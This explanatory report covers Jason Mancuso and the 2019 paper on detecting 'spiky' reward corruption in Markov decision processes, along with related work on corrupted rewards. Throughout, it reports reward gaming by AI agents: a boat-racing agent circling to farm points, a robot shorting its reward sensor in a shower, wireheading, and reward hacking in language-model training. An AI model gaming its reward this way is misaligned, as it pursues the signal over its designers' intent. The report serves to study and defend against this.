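# Jason Mancuso and the detection of spiky reward corruption in Markov decision processes

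## Jason Mancuso and the problem of corrupted reward

Jason Mancuso is a machine-learning engineer who works mainly on software for training and running models on private data. PyCon's speaker page, *Jason Mancuso*, credits him with foundational contributions to the open-source libraries PySyft, TF Encrypted and Moose.

Mancuso also co-wrote a paper on AI safety, *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019), with Tomasz Kisielewski, David Lindner and Alok Singh. It concerns agents that learn from rewards when some of those rewards are wrong, and it offers a way to find the situations where this happens.

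The paper came out of the second AI Safety Camp, a programme for people who wanted to enter safety research, held in Prague from 4 to 14 October 2018. Participants prepared for seven weeks in small online study groups, then spent ten days working in teams to produce a paper, a long blog post or a code repository. The organisers' suggested topics included wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. Mancuso, Kisielewski, Lindner and Singh formed the "Corrupt Reward MDPs" team, did much of the work at the camp and share equal authorship. Mancuso worked at Dropout Labs in 2019, according to a conference programme (O'Reilly, 2019).

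The four thanked Victoria Krakovna, Tom Everitt, Rohin Shah, Jan Leike and Geoffrey Irving for feedback. Krakovna and Everitt had helped define the problem two years earlier. The team posted the paper on 30 June 2019 and presented it that August in Macao, at the safety workshop of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). The workshop's papers appear in the *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019*.

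### Reward, policies and regret

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by scoring what it does. The designers supply a reward, a number the agent receives at each step, rather than instructions for performing the task. The agent adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible.

The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states the agent can be in, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward for each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. While the agent is learning, its policy may also depend on everything it has observed so far.

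Regret is how much less true reward a policy earns than the best possible policy. If G(π) stands for the total true reward that policy π can expect to collect, then

regret of π = (largest G any policy can reach) − G(π).

Suppose the best policy would collect a reward of 90 over 100 steps and the agent's policy collects 70. The agent's regret is 20, or 0.2 per step. With rewards between 0 and 1, a regret close to 1 per step is about as bad as an agent can do. When the environment is not known in advance, the usual measure is worst-case regret, the largest regret over all the environments in some class.

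### When the agent sees the wrong number

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a well-known example from the boat-racing game CoastRunners in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. OpenAI's agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

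*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) treats the boat race as one of several cases of a single problem. In another, hypothetical case, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reads the maximum. The paper also includes wireheading, and an agent that learns by watching a person and always misreads what the person does in one particular state. A badly chosen scoring rule and a wet sensor are very different faults, but both give the agent a high reward in a state where the reward the designers intended is low.

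Random error is easier to handle. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) assumes that each reward reading is arbitrary with a small probability and otherwise comes from the true distribution. If that probability is 5 per cent, a thousand visits to a state yield about 950 uncorrupted readings, enough to outweigh the rest. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) addresses random flips in the pass-or-fail rewards used by a method for training language models. These flips bias the average predictably. If a true 1 becomes 0 with probability a, and a true 0 becomes 1 with probability b, then the observed average equals b + (1 − a − b) × the true average, and anyone who knows a and b can normally solve for the true average.

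Neither repair works for the shower. An agent that visits it a thousand times gets a reading of 1 every time, and these wrong readings are identical to the readings from a state whose true reward is 1.

Everitt and colleagues model this with a corrupt reward MDP (CRMDP), an MDP in which the observed reward may differ from the true reward in some states. Their C is a function that takes a state and its true reward and returns the reward the agent observes. In the shower, it returns 1 whatever the true reward is. The 2019 paper uses C for the observed reward itself, as this report does from here on, so each state s has a true reward R(s) and an observed reward C(s). A state is corrupt if C(s) differs from R(s). The agent observes only C, but its regret is calculated from R.

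### Why the general problem has no solution

Everitt and colleagues prove that if any true reward function can be paired with any observed one, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst policy. They call this a no-free-lunch theorem, after similar results in optimisation.

The proof pairs each environment with a second one that has the same states, actions and observed reward C, but whose true reward in each state is 1 − R(s). Because the agent sees only C, it has the same experiences in both environments and behaves identically. If it collects true reward G over t steps in the first environment, it collects t − G in the second.

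Suppose that over 100 steps the best policy in the original environment collects a reward of 90 and the worst collects 10. An agent that collects 70 has a regret of 20. In the mirror, the same behaviour collects 30, while the policy that was worst in the original collects 90, so the agent's regret is 60. The two regrets add up to 80 whatever the agent does. If it collects 85 in the original, for example, its regrets are 5 and 75. In general, if the best total is M, the worst is m and the agent's is G, the regrets sum to (M − G) + (G − m) = M − m. One of them must therefore be at least half the gap between M and m. Applying this argument to the environment with the widest gap gives the theorem.

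For the robot, this means leaving the shower is no safer than staying in it. It could bake cakes instead, but the reward it observes for cakes might be the corrupt one and the shower reward correct. Everitt and colleagues summarise the theorem by saying that no agent can outperform a random one. That is slightly stronger than the inequality, which gives a lower bound on every policy's worst-case regret but does not show that random behaviour attains it.

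The mirror argument also depends on extensive corruption. If the original environment has none, its mirror is corrupt in every state except those with a reward of exactly one half. A limit on the number of corrupt states would rule out most such mirrors, and Everitt and colleagues adopt this kind of assumption.

### Stronger assumptions, and agents that still fail

They divide the states into safe ones, where the designers have made sure that the reward is correct, and risky ones, of which at most q are corrupt. A laboratory where engineers have checked the sensors might count as safe. They also consider assuming instead that observed and true reward never differ by more than a small amount, but all their examples violate this, since a corrupt state can have a very high observed reward and no true reward.

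Later work has related the observed and true rewards in other ways. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) assumes that the observed reward correlates with the hidden true reward under a trusted reference policy. Reward hacking then means that a policy optimised for the observed reward earns less true reward than the reference policy. The correlation limits how much the two rewards differ on average along the paths the reference policy takes, whereas a cap of q limits how many states have wrong rewards but not the size of each error.

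Everitt and colleagues also make the environment easy, so that a failure is more telling. The agent can get from any state to any other and stay in any state, and good states are plentiful. At least half of the risky states, for example, have a true reward of at least one half. They concede that real tasks seldom let an agent stay in one state and keep collecting reward.

The failure concerns two idealised Bayesian agents, which hold a probability distribution over possible environments and update it as they observe. One maximises expected observed reward, as ordinary reinforcement learning does. The other maximises expected true reward and uses its observations only as evidence. In some classes of easy environments, both agents suffer a worst-case regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of risky states, even though the second agent might seem likely to avoid the shower.

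In a simple example, an agent explores ten states whose observed rewards are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and at most two of the states are corrupt. The agent then settles in the state it judges best, say the one showing 1.0. The same observations fit an environment in which that state has a true reward of 0.1 and the state showing 0.1 has a true reward of 1.0. Only two states are corrupt there, so the assumptions hold, but the agent stays where it is for good and loses 0.9 at every step. Reasoning about true reward does not help, because no observation it could make would distinguish this environment from one in which every observed reward is correct. The result implies only that near-total failure is possible under the assumptions, not that such agents fail in most environments.

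### Information from elsewhere

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by visiting that state, so it gets no evidence from elsewhere that a corrupt state's high reward is wrong. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about a state's reward while it is in a different state. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower deserves a reward.

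Their smallest example has two states, rewards of 0 or 1, and at most one corrupt state. From each state the agent receives a report on both, and both reports give 0 for the first state and 1 for the second. If either reward were wrong, both states would have to be corrupt, which the assumption forbids, so the agent knows the rewards are correct. An ordinary agent observes only the reward of the state it is in, so it sees 0 in the first and 1 in the second. It can rule out the case in which both readings are wrong, but the other three combinations of true rewards remain possible.

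In general, the agent can learn every true reward if each state is observable either from a safe state or from more than 2q states, where q is the maximum number of wrong reports about a state. In the second case, most of the reports must be correct. Under these conditions, the regret per step of the Bayesian agent that aims at true reward falls to zero over time.

Everitt and colleagues think careful human evaluations given in a safe place could meet the condition. They think learning values from stories could too, since a story can describe almost any state from almost anywhere. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where the agent infers the reward from a person's actions, is a borderline case because those actions mostly give information about nearby states.

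The guarantee shows what is possible in principle. In the proof, the agent moves at random, and the bound on its learning time grows exponentially with the distance across the environment. For ten states, four actions and a longest expected journey of five steps, the bound is about 21 billion steps. The vote also protects only against errors that depend on where the agent is when it receives a report. If the human evaluator has a consistent bias, every report may repeat it.

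### Choosing at random among good options

When no outside information is available, Everitt and colleagues use quantilisation, an idea from Jessica Taylor. The agent visits every state, lists those whose observed reward is at least some threshold δ, picks one at random and stays there. If a corrupt state has the highest observed reward, an agent that always takes the maximum is certain to end up in it, while an agent that picks at random ends up there only some of the time.

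The regret bound follows from a short calculation. At most q of the listed states are corrupt, and in the worst case those are worth 0 and the rest are worth δ. The assumption that good states are plentiful puts at least (1 − δ)|S| states on the list, where |S| is the number of all states. A high threshold promises more reward from each sound state but shortens the list, so the corrupt states take up more of it. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), which keeps the regret per step to at most

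1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))².

If 0.1 per cent of states are corrupt, this is about 0.06. At 4 per cent it is already 0.36.

Not every kind of randomness works. If one action leads to a sound state and a hundred lead to a corrupt one, an agent that sometimes acts at random will usually return to the corrupt state. The quantilising agent avoids this problem by drawing from a list that includes each state only once.

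Everitt and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles gave 0.1. They compared the quantilising agent with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action, and with a softmax version that chooses actions more randomly. Each agent ran 100 times for a million steps. The table gives the average true reward per step.

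| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. Its observed reward was high, at about 0.92 in all three set-ups. The quantilising agent earned far more true reward in most cases, but its results varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 0.32 to 0.39 with four goal tiles), as expected of an agent that makes a single random draw and keeps the result.

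The results for two and four goal tiles are close to what chance predicts. Only the goal tiles and the corrupt tile qualify at all three thresholds, so choosing evenly among them should average 0.60 with two goals and 0.72 with four. With one goal, it should average 0.45 at every threshold, but the results at δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.8 are far lower, so the simulated agent evidently did not behave like the one in the theorem in that set-up. The bound of 0.36 does not apply to any of these grids because they have too few good tiles.

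In most tasks, including the boat race, an agent cannot stop in one good state. Everitt and colleagues define a general version that draws at random among whole policies, designed so that different policies get their reward from different states. It must first estimate the value of every fixed policy, and a grid of 25 tiles with five actions has about 3 × 10¹⁷ of them. They say the definition is for theoretical purposes only.

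A quantilising agent never learns which tile is corrupt, and decoupled feedback requires information from beyond the agent's own reward. Mancuso and his co-authors tried to identify the corrupt states using only ordinary reward observations and a measure of distance between states. They assumed that true reward changes gradually from one state to the next, while corrupt rewards appear as spikes.

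## Finding the corrupted states

Besides the observed rewards, the method in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* needs a distance d(s, s′) between every pair of states and a way to score how badly a state's observed reward fits with those of other states. The user has to supply both the distance and the scoring method.

The distance limits how much the true reward can change. If two states are 3 apart, their true rewards may differ by at most 3:

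|R(s) − R(s′)| ≤ d(s, s′).

This is a Lipschitz condition in which the constant multiplying the distance is 1, so d is in the same units as the reward. Designers who multiply every reward by ten must also multiply d by ten.

The agent can check the condition on C but not on R. Two states violate it if |C(s) − C(s′)| > d(s, s′). If the true reward is smooth, at least one of the two observed rewards must then be wrong. A single violation doesn't show which one, so the method uses the number or size of the violations each state is involved in.

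A Lipschitz violation measure, written LV_A(s), scores a state s against a set of states A. Mancuso and his co-authors define two. The first counts violations:

NLV_A(s) = the number of states s′ in A with |C(s) − C(s′)| > d(s, s′).

The second adds up their sizes:

TLV_A(s) = the sum over all s′ in A of max(0, |C(s) − C(s′)| − d(s, s′)).

The paper has "min" where this formula has "max". That must be a typo, because the paper describes the measure as the total size of the violations. With "min", a violating pair would add nothing to the score, and a pair that easily satisfies the condition would make it negative.

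A small example has five states in a row, numbered 1 to 5, with d(i, j) = |i − j|. The true reward is 0 everywhere, and the observed rewards are 0, 0, 10, 0, 0. State 3 violates the condition against all four other states, so its count is 4. Each of the others violates it only against state 3, so their counts are 1. The totals are 34 for state 3 and 8 or 9 for the rest, so the corrupt state ranks highest by a wide margin on both measures.

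### Three assumptions

A Spiky CRMDP is one where this always happens. Write Sᶜ for the set of corrupt states, Sⁿ for the non-corrupt ones and S for all of them. The definition has three parts:

1. The true reward is smooth: |R(s) − R(s′)| ≤ d(s, s′) for all s and s′ in S.
2. Every corrupt state violates the condition against at least one non-corrupt state: LV_Sⁿ(s) > 0 for every s in Sᶜ.
3. Every corrupt state has a higher score than every non-corrupt state: LV_S(s) > LV_S(s′) for every s in Sᶜ and s′ in Sⁿ.

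The second assumption covers a case that the third does not, in which two corrupt states violate the condition only against each other. Both would score higher than every non-corrupt state, but once the agent discarded one, the other would have no remaining violations.

None of the three directly limits the number of corrupt states, whereas Everitt and colleagues capped it at q. The designer must know how quickly the true reward can change, but does not have to name any state as safe.

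### The algorithm

Given the observed reward of every state, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Score each state against all the others and sort the states from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Take the first state on the list and score it again, this time only against states that have no mark.
3. If the new score is above zero, mark the state as corrupt and repeat step 2 with the next state on the list.
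4. If the new score is zero, stop.

Proposition 1 of the paper is that in a Spiky CRMDP the algorithm marks exactly the corrupt states. By the third assumption, all the corrupt states come before the non-corrupt ones in the algorithm's list. While the algorithm works through the corrupt states, every non-corrupt state is still unmarked, so by the second assumption each corrupt state still has a violation and is marked. When the algorithm reaches the first non-corrupt state, only non-corrupt states remain unmarked. Their observed rewards are their true rewards, which are smooth by the first assumption, so the new score is zero and the algorithm stops.

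The second scoring determines where the algorithm stops. Non-corrupt states often have positive scores at first because a corrupt neighbour counts against them, so a rule that discarded every state with a violation would also discard good states. The user doesn't need to choose a cut-off or know in advance how many states are corrupt. The method also takes little computation, since a grid of 25 cells has 300 pairs to compare.

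The algorithm uses only C, d and the violation measure, which the agent has. Two Spiky CRMDPs that agree on these must therefore have the same corrupt states. The no-free-lunch theorem, which uses mirror environments, does not apply under these assumptions. Only a state with a true reward of exactly one half can be non-corrupt in both an environment and its mirror, so unless every non-corrupt state has that reward, at most one of the two can be spiky.

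Smoothness alone would not have been enough. If R is smooth, then so is the mirror's true reward, 1 − R, because flipping the rewards doesn't change the size of the differences between them. In the mirror of an uncorrupted environment, the wrong rewards cause no violations, so the mirror satisfies the first assumption but not the second.

### Two corrupt corners

The paper's "Corners" environment is a 5-by-5 grid with two corrupt corner cells. Each has an observed reward of 11 and a true reward of 6. The distance between two cells is the Manhattan distance, the number of horizontal and vertical steps between them.

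Each corrupt corner violates the condition against eight non-corrupt cells. Five of these violations follow from the size of the error, because an error more than twice the distance to a non-corrupt state always produces a violation against it. The error here is 5, so the corner violates the condition against the two cells one step away and the three cells two steps away. A cell two steps away, for example, can have a true reward of at most 6 + 2 = 8, which is 3 below the observed 11, when the distance allows a difference of only 2. The other three violations involve cells further away whose rewards are low enough.

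Both corners show 11, so they do not violate the condition with each other, and each has a count of 8. The agent's starting cell has a count of 2, one violation with each corner, and no other non-corrupt cell has more than 1. By subtraction, 14 cells have one violation and eight have none.

The algorithm takes one corner, finds eight violations and marks it. It does the same with the other corner. It then takes the starting cell, whose only two violations were against the corners. The starting cell now has no violations against unmarked cells, so the algorithm stops with exactly the two corrupt cells marked.

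### When the assumptions fail

The row of five states shows what happens when the definition is not met. These cases are not from the paper. The distance is still |i − j|, and each score is the number of violations.

| Observed rewards | True rewards | Violations per state | States marked | States actually corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 | all 0 | 1, 1, 4, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | all 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | none | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
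| 0, 0, 10, 10, 10 | all 0 | 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 | 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 4, 1, 1 | 3 | none |

In the second row, the corruption rises by 1 at each step, the most the distance allows. Four of the five observed rewards are wrong, but none of the errors can be detected. An agent that trusted the result would head for state 5 and earn nothing there. A reward error that grows gradually as the agent moves towards some region would look like this.

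The third row is worse, because the algorithm marks the wrong states. The three corrupt states are consistent with one another, so each violates the condition only against the two non-corrupt states, while each non-corrupt state violates it against all three corrupt ones. The algorithm marks states 1 and 2, finds that the remaining three are consistent and stops. Adding up the sizes of the violations does not help, because states 1 and 2 have totals of 21 and 24, while the corrupt states have 17, 15 and 13. The answer would be correct in a spiky environment with the same observed rewards, where the true reward is 10 everywhere and states 1 and 2 are corrupt, but the actual environment is not spiky.

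The last row has the same observed rewards as the first, but here they are all correct. State 3 is a real goal with a reward of 10, and the algorithm discards it. Everitt and colleagues remark that rewards in practice are often sparse, and a task that gives a reward only at the goal has this kind of jump. The designer could multiply the distance by ten to allow for the jump, but then the algorithm would also accept a false 10 in the same state.

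The margin for detecting corruption can be thin, as in the 25-tile grid on which Everitt and colleagues tested their quantilising agent. Goal tiles there are worth 0.9 and empty tiles 0.1, so the distance must allow rewards to differ by 0.8 between adjacent tiles. The corrupt tile has an observed reward of 1.0. If all its neighbours are empty, it differs from each by 0.9, and the algorithm detects it. With an observed reward of 0.9, it would have looked like another goal tile.

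### Errors that agree with one another

The algorithm can still find the corrupt states when they are the majority. If the observed rewards in the third row of the table were 0, 0, 10, 20, 30, with the true reward still 0 everywhere, states 3, 4 and 5 would be corrupt. Each would violate the condition with the other two as well as with states 1 and 2, giving it a count of 4. States 1 and 2 would still have a count of 3 each. The algorithm would correctly mark states 3, 4 and 5.

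With the other measure, the algorithm fails on the same numbers. The totals for states 1 to 5 are 51, 54, 44, 53 and 80, so it checks the states in the order 5, 2, 4, 1, 3. Each of the first four still has a violation when the algorithm reaches it, so the algorithm marks all four and leaves only state 3, which is corrupt. Whether an environment is spiky can therefore depend on the violation measure as well as the distance.

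Research on label noise, meaning wrong answers in the data used to train a classifier, was one of the paper's inspirations and had found a similar pattern. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks to recognise handwritten digits and added 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. The best network got 91 per cent of its test digits right. Random labels mostly cancel out, and the networks kept working as long as the correct label was at least slightly more common than any wrong one.

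Clustered errors are much more harmful than scattered ones. In *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018) changed 20 per cent of the labels in a set of digit images. When they spread the changes at random, a network reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy. When they gave whole groups of similar images the same wrong label, accuracy fell to about 80 per cent. Their explanation is that a network's prediction tends to match the most common label among similar training examples. Scattered errors are seldom the most common label in such a group, but if an annotator labels every poodle a cat, "cat" becomes the most common label among images of poodles.

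Counting violations works like a majority vote, so it can pick out the wrong states when most of a group is corrupted. If the observed rewards are 0, 0, 10, 10, 10 and the 10s are false, the count will point to the two correct 0s. This is more worrying for rewards than for labels because many of the faults that concern safety researchers are systematic, and one cause could easily produce the same false reward in a whole group of neighbouring states. For example, a sensor that shorts out in the shower may well short out in the bath.

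### Where the distance comes from

The number of steps between states is an obvious distance to use on a grid, but most tasks have no obvious choice. Even on a grid, someone has to know that the true reward changes by no more than 1 per step.

The idea of using a distance this way came from work on fairness. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) wanted classifiers to treat similar people similarly, for example when choosing which credit cards to advertise to them. Their classifier gives each person a probability for each possible outcome. To be fair, the probabilities for two people may differ by no more than the distance between those people. They also noted that the same condition can be used to detect unfairness in an existing classifier, which is close to what the 2019 paper does with reward.

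A classifier that meets the condition is fair under that definition, even if it treats everyone identically, but a reward function can meet the condition and still be false, as with the rewards 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.

Dwork and colleagues called justifying access to the distance one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. They expected a regulator or a civil rights organisation to propose it and the public to debate it. Existing credit scores might be a starting point, and machine learning could help build it, but comparisons between different social groups might need human judgment. They also considered asking a panel of experts about selected pairs of people, and wondered how few of these costly questions would be enough.

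Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, wrote that the need for a task-specific distance had prevented the use of individual fairness in practice. She proposed approximating the distance from the judgments of a human arbiter who knows the field and has no explicit biases. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020) still described the literature on learning such distances as scarce. A reward designer could copy the arbiter approach by asking people how much the worth of two states can differ. Like decoupled feedback, this would bring in information from outside the agent's own reward, and it would be equally vulnerable to a consistent human bias.

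Mancuso and his co-authors suggest learning the distance d from records of the agent's movements through its environment. They cite a method from *Metric Learning for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Taylor, Kulis and Sha, 2011) that compares moves the agent made with the same action at around the same time, finds those most alike in direction and length, and adjusts the weight of each state variable so that similar moves end up closer together. Taylor and colleagues tested it on six versions of a task in which an underpowered car has to climb out of a valley, and the agent learned faster with the adjusted distance.

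The method does not use the reward, so corrupt rewards cannot distort the distance. But this also means the distance may not reflect differences in true reward. A robot may move in the same way through a clean room and a dirty one, and the two could end up close together although their true rewards are far apart. The training comparisons are also relative, of the form "this pair is closer than that pair", so someone would still have to decide how much the reward may change per unit of distance. The examples above show that the results depend heavily on that number.

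Other learned distances do use the reward. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) describes a bisimulation metric as the sum of two terms, one for the difference between two states' rewards and one for the difference between the states likely to follow them. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) recounts a proof that one such distance bounds the difference between two states' optimal values, the most reward an agent can collect in the long run from each state.

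Using this metric to find corruption is circular, though. Suppose the reward term has a weight of 1 and the agent computes it from the observed reward. Then d(s, s′) is at least |C(s) − C(s′)| for every pair of states, so no violation can occur. For example, if a corrupted state has an observed reward of 10 and the state next to it has 0, the metric puts them at least 10 apart. Computing the metric from the true reward would automatically satisfy the first assumption, but an agent that had the true reward would not need the metric.

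The difficulty has carried over to language models. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) infer, as the 2019 paper did, that if the true reward is smooth and two similar responses get very different scores, at least one of the scores is wrong. They prove that the scoring model's minimum error in predicting people's preferences grows as the language model produces such pairs more often and as the gaps between their scores widen. They add a penalty to training that steers the language model away from sharp peaks in the reward, rather than trying to find the wrong scores. In a test on school mathematics problems, where a second language model graded the answers, the penalty prevented a collapse in true reward that occurred without it.

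The proof by Ackermann and colleagues needs a distance between responses, which they concede is difficult to define for language models. They suggest measuring it in the model's internal representation, where responses with similar meanings should lie close together. They also leave open whether their penalty keeps a model out of regions where the reward is flat but wrong, as in the earlier example of 0, 0, 10, 10, 10.

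## Learning a good policy after detection

Once the algorithm has marked a state as corrupt, the agent knows that the observed reward there is wrong, but it still needs some reward to learn from. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* gets one from the smoothness condition. The true reward of a state s must lie within d(s, s′) of the reward of every non-corrupt state s′, which leaves a range with these ends:

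lb(s) = the largest value of R(s′) − d(s, s′) over all s′ in Sⁿ

ub(s) = the smallest value of R(s′) + d(s, s′) over all s′ in Sⁿ.

These are the lower and upper Lipschitz bounds. The agent can compute both, because R equals C in every non-corrupt state. If s is non-corrupt, both bounds equal R(s).

The paper's results for the Corners grid fit a simple layout. With the agent's starting cell at the top left, the observed rewards are:

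| | Col. 0 | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 11 |
| Row 1 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Row 2 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Row 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Row 4 | 11 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

The two 11s are the corrupt corners, where the true reward is 6. In the top-right corner, the 7 one step below means the true reward is at least 6, and the 6 one step to the left means it is at most 7. No other cell narrows the range, so lb = 6 and ub = 7.

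### How much a policy can lose

Proposition 2 uses these ranges to limit regret. Let G_lb(π) be the total reward policy π would expect if every state's reward were its lower bound, and G_ub(π) the total if every reward were its upper bound. The true total lies between them, so

regret of π ≤ (largest G_ub any policy can reach) − G_lb(π).

Mancuso and his coauthors admit that this bound can be very loose, because it assumes the best case for the rival policy and the worst case for π, even in states that both visit. If the optimal policy spends 100 steps in a corrupt state whose reward range is 6 to 7, the bound on its regret is at least 100, although its actual regret is 0. The bound can be even looser for isolated states, where the range can be as wide as twice the distance to the nearest non-corrupt state.

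They nevertheless suggest using the bound to choose questions for a human supervisor. An answer about a corrupt state replaces that state's range with a single number, so the agent could ask about the state whose answer would lower the bound the most.

### Training on the lower bound

Proposition 3 says that an agent can simply train on lb, provided that some optimal policy avoids all the corrupt states. Call that policy π*, and let π′ be a policy that earns the most when the reward is lb. Then:

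1. G(π′) ≥ G_lb(π′), because the true reward is never below lb.
2. G_lb(π′) ≥ G_lb(π*), because π′ is the best policy for lb.
3. G_lb(π*) = G(π*), because π* visits only non-corrupt states, where lb equals R.

So π′ earns at least as much true reward as π* and is also optimal. The proof does not depend on how the agent learns, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm that can find the best policy for lb will work. Training on ub would not guarantee an optimal policy, because a corrupt state far from any other could have a high upper bound but a low true reward, and the agent would head for it.

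If every optimal policy passes through a corrupt state, only the third line fails. The agent's regret is then at most the total gap between the true reward and lb along the best route. Suppose the top-right corner had a true reward of 7. Its lower bound would still be 6, so an agent choosing between staying there and staying in a distant non-corrupt cell worth 6.5 would pick the distant cell and lose 0.5 per step.

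### Detecting corruption while learning

The detection algorithm starts with the observed reward of every state, which an agent exploring a new environment doesn't have. The paper's Algorithm 2 instead runs alongside the learning algorithm. It ranks and marks the states the agent has visited, replaces the reward of each marked state with a lower bound computed from the unmarked ones, and trains the agent on the corrected rewards.

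Learning a good policy after detection requires a stronger version of the third assumption, which the paper calls 3′. Corrupt states must have higher violation scores than non-corrupt ones within the sets of visited states, not only in S as a whole. This is hard to satisfy early in training. If the agent has seen only a corrupt corner and one of its neighbours, each violates the condition against the other, so their scores are equal.

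The agent must also count each state once, however often it visits. Suppose it walks along the top edge of Corners and then stays in the corrupt corner for five steps, having seen five cells in total. If it counts each cell once, the corner has four violations and the other cells have one each, so the corner ranks first.

Counting every visit reverses the order. The corner still has four violations, but each of the other cells now has five, one for each step the agent spent in the corner. The algorithm would mark the four correct cells and keep the false 11. The marked cells' new lower bounds would be 7, 8, 9 and 10, rising towards the corner. The correction would therefore encourage the agent to go back there.

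### Results on two grids

The team tested the method with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Their baselines were PPO trained on the observed reward and PPO trained on the true reward.

In Corners, the agent trained on the observed reward collected an observed total of 73 per episode, but its true total was 48. With Algorithm 2, the agent reached a true total of 64. It needed 57,000 episodes, 1.81 times the 31,410 needed by the agent trained on the true reward.

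The layout above reproduces all three totals if an episode has eight moves and the agent receives a reward after each. The first agent goes along an edge, collects 6 three times, and spends the other five moves in the corrupt corner. It observes 18 + 5 × 11 = 73 but earns 18 + 5 × 6 = 48. The best route zigzags down the diagonal to the opposite corner and collects 6 + 7 + 7 + 8 + 8 + 9 + 9 + 10 = 64. An agent that trusts its observations prefers the edge route, because 73 is more than 64, and earns 16 less than it could have. Proposition 2 is exact in this case, since it also gives 64 − 48 = 16.

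The second grid, OnTheWay, has corrupt cells on the way to the best rewards. Proposition 3 does not apply if every best route crosses a corrupt cell, but the agent can still lose nothing when the lower bounds on its route equal the true rewards. The agent again learned the optimal policy, but took 2.08 times as many episodes as the true-reward baseline.

The paper's picture of OnTheWay labels the inner corrupt cells with a true reward of 6, which is probably a mistake. A reward of 6 would break the smoothness condition. Both that condition and the total of 64 in the results table imply a true reward of 8.

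These experiments show that the method works when its assumptions hold and the designer has supplied a suitable distance. Each grid has only a few corrupt cells and a reward that rises gently, so the results give little evidence of how the method would perform on tasks with sparse rewards or millions of states. No known paper extends the method or tests it at a larger scale.

### What each remedy must assume

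The spiky method and the two remedies proposed by Everitt and colleagues rest on different assumptions.

| Remedy | Assumption about corruption | Other requirements | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled feedback | At most q states give false reports | Reports on each state from a safe state or from more than 2q states | Regret per step falls to zero |
| Quantilisation (simple version) | At most q states are corrupt | Many good states, and the ability to stay in any of them | Regret per step of at most 1 − (1 − √(q/\|S\|))² |
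| Spiky detection with lb | Corrupt states have the highest violation scores | A distance under which true reward is smooth, and an optimal policy that avoids corrupt states | No regret once the agent has learned the best policy for lb |

Suppose an agent in Corners could stay in any cell indefinitely. If it trusted its observations, it would settle in a corrupt corner and get a true reward of 6 per step. A quantilising agent that picked at random among the six cells with an observed reward of at least 9, two of them corrupt, would average about 8.2. An agent using spiky detection would settle in the cell with a true reward of 10.

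Decoupled feedback would lead there too, but with two unreliable cells and no safe ones, the agent would need reports on each cell from at least five places. Everitt and colleagues remark that slightly weaker conditions would be enough if the agent identified corrupt states one at a time and excluded them. The 2019 algorithm works in much the same way, but it uses distances instead of reports.

Quantilisation has the weakest guarantee of the three, but it does not require the corrupt rewards to look unusual. It would still work if a cluster of false rewards agreed with one another, as long as the cluster was small compared with the number of good states. Everitt and colleagues point out that choosing at random would not help if corruption affected states at random, rather than the ones the agent prefers.

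### Research on corrupted samples

Much of the later theory assumes a limit on how much of the data is wrong, rather than anything about where the errors are. In *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (2024), an adversary may alter a fraction ε of the rewards an agent receives. The algorithm stores past rewards and uses them at each step to make estimates that resist the altered values. It learns about as fast as the best known methods do without an attack, apart from an unavoidable error that grows in proportion to ε. This result holds even if the true rewards have no upper limit, provided their variance is finite.

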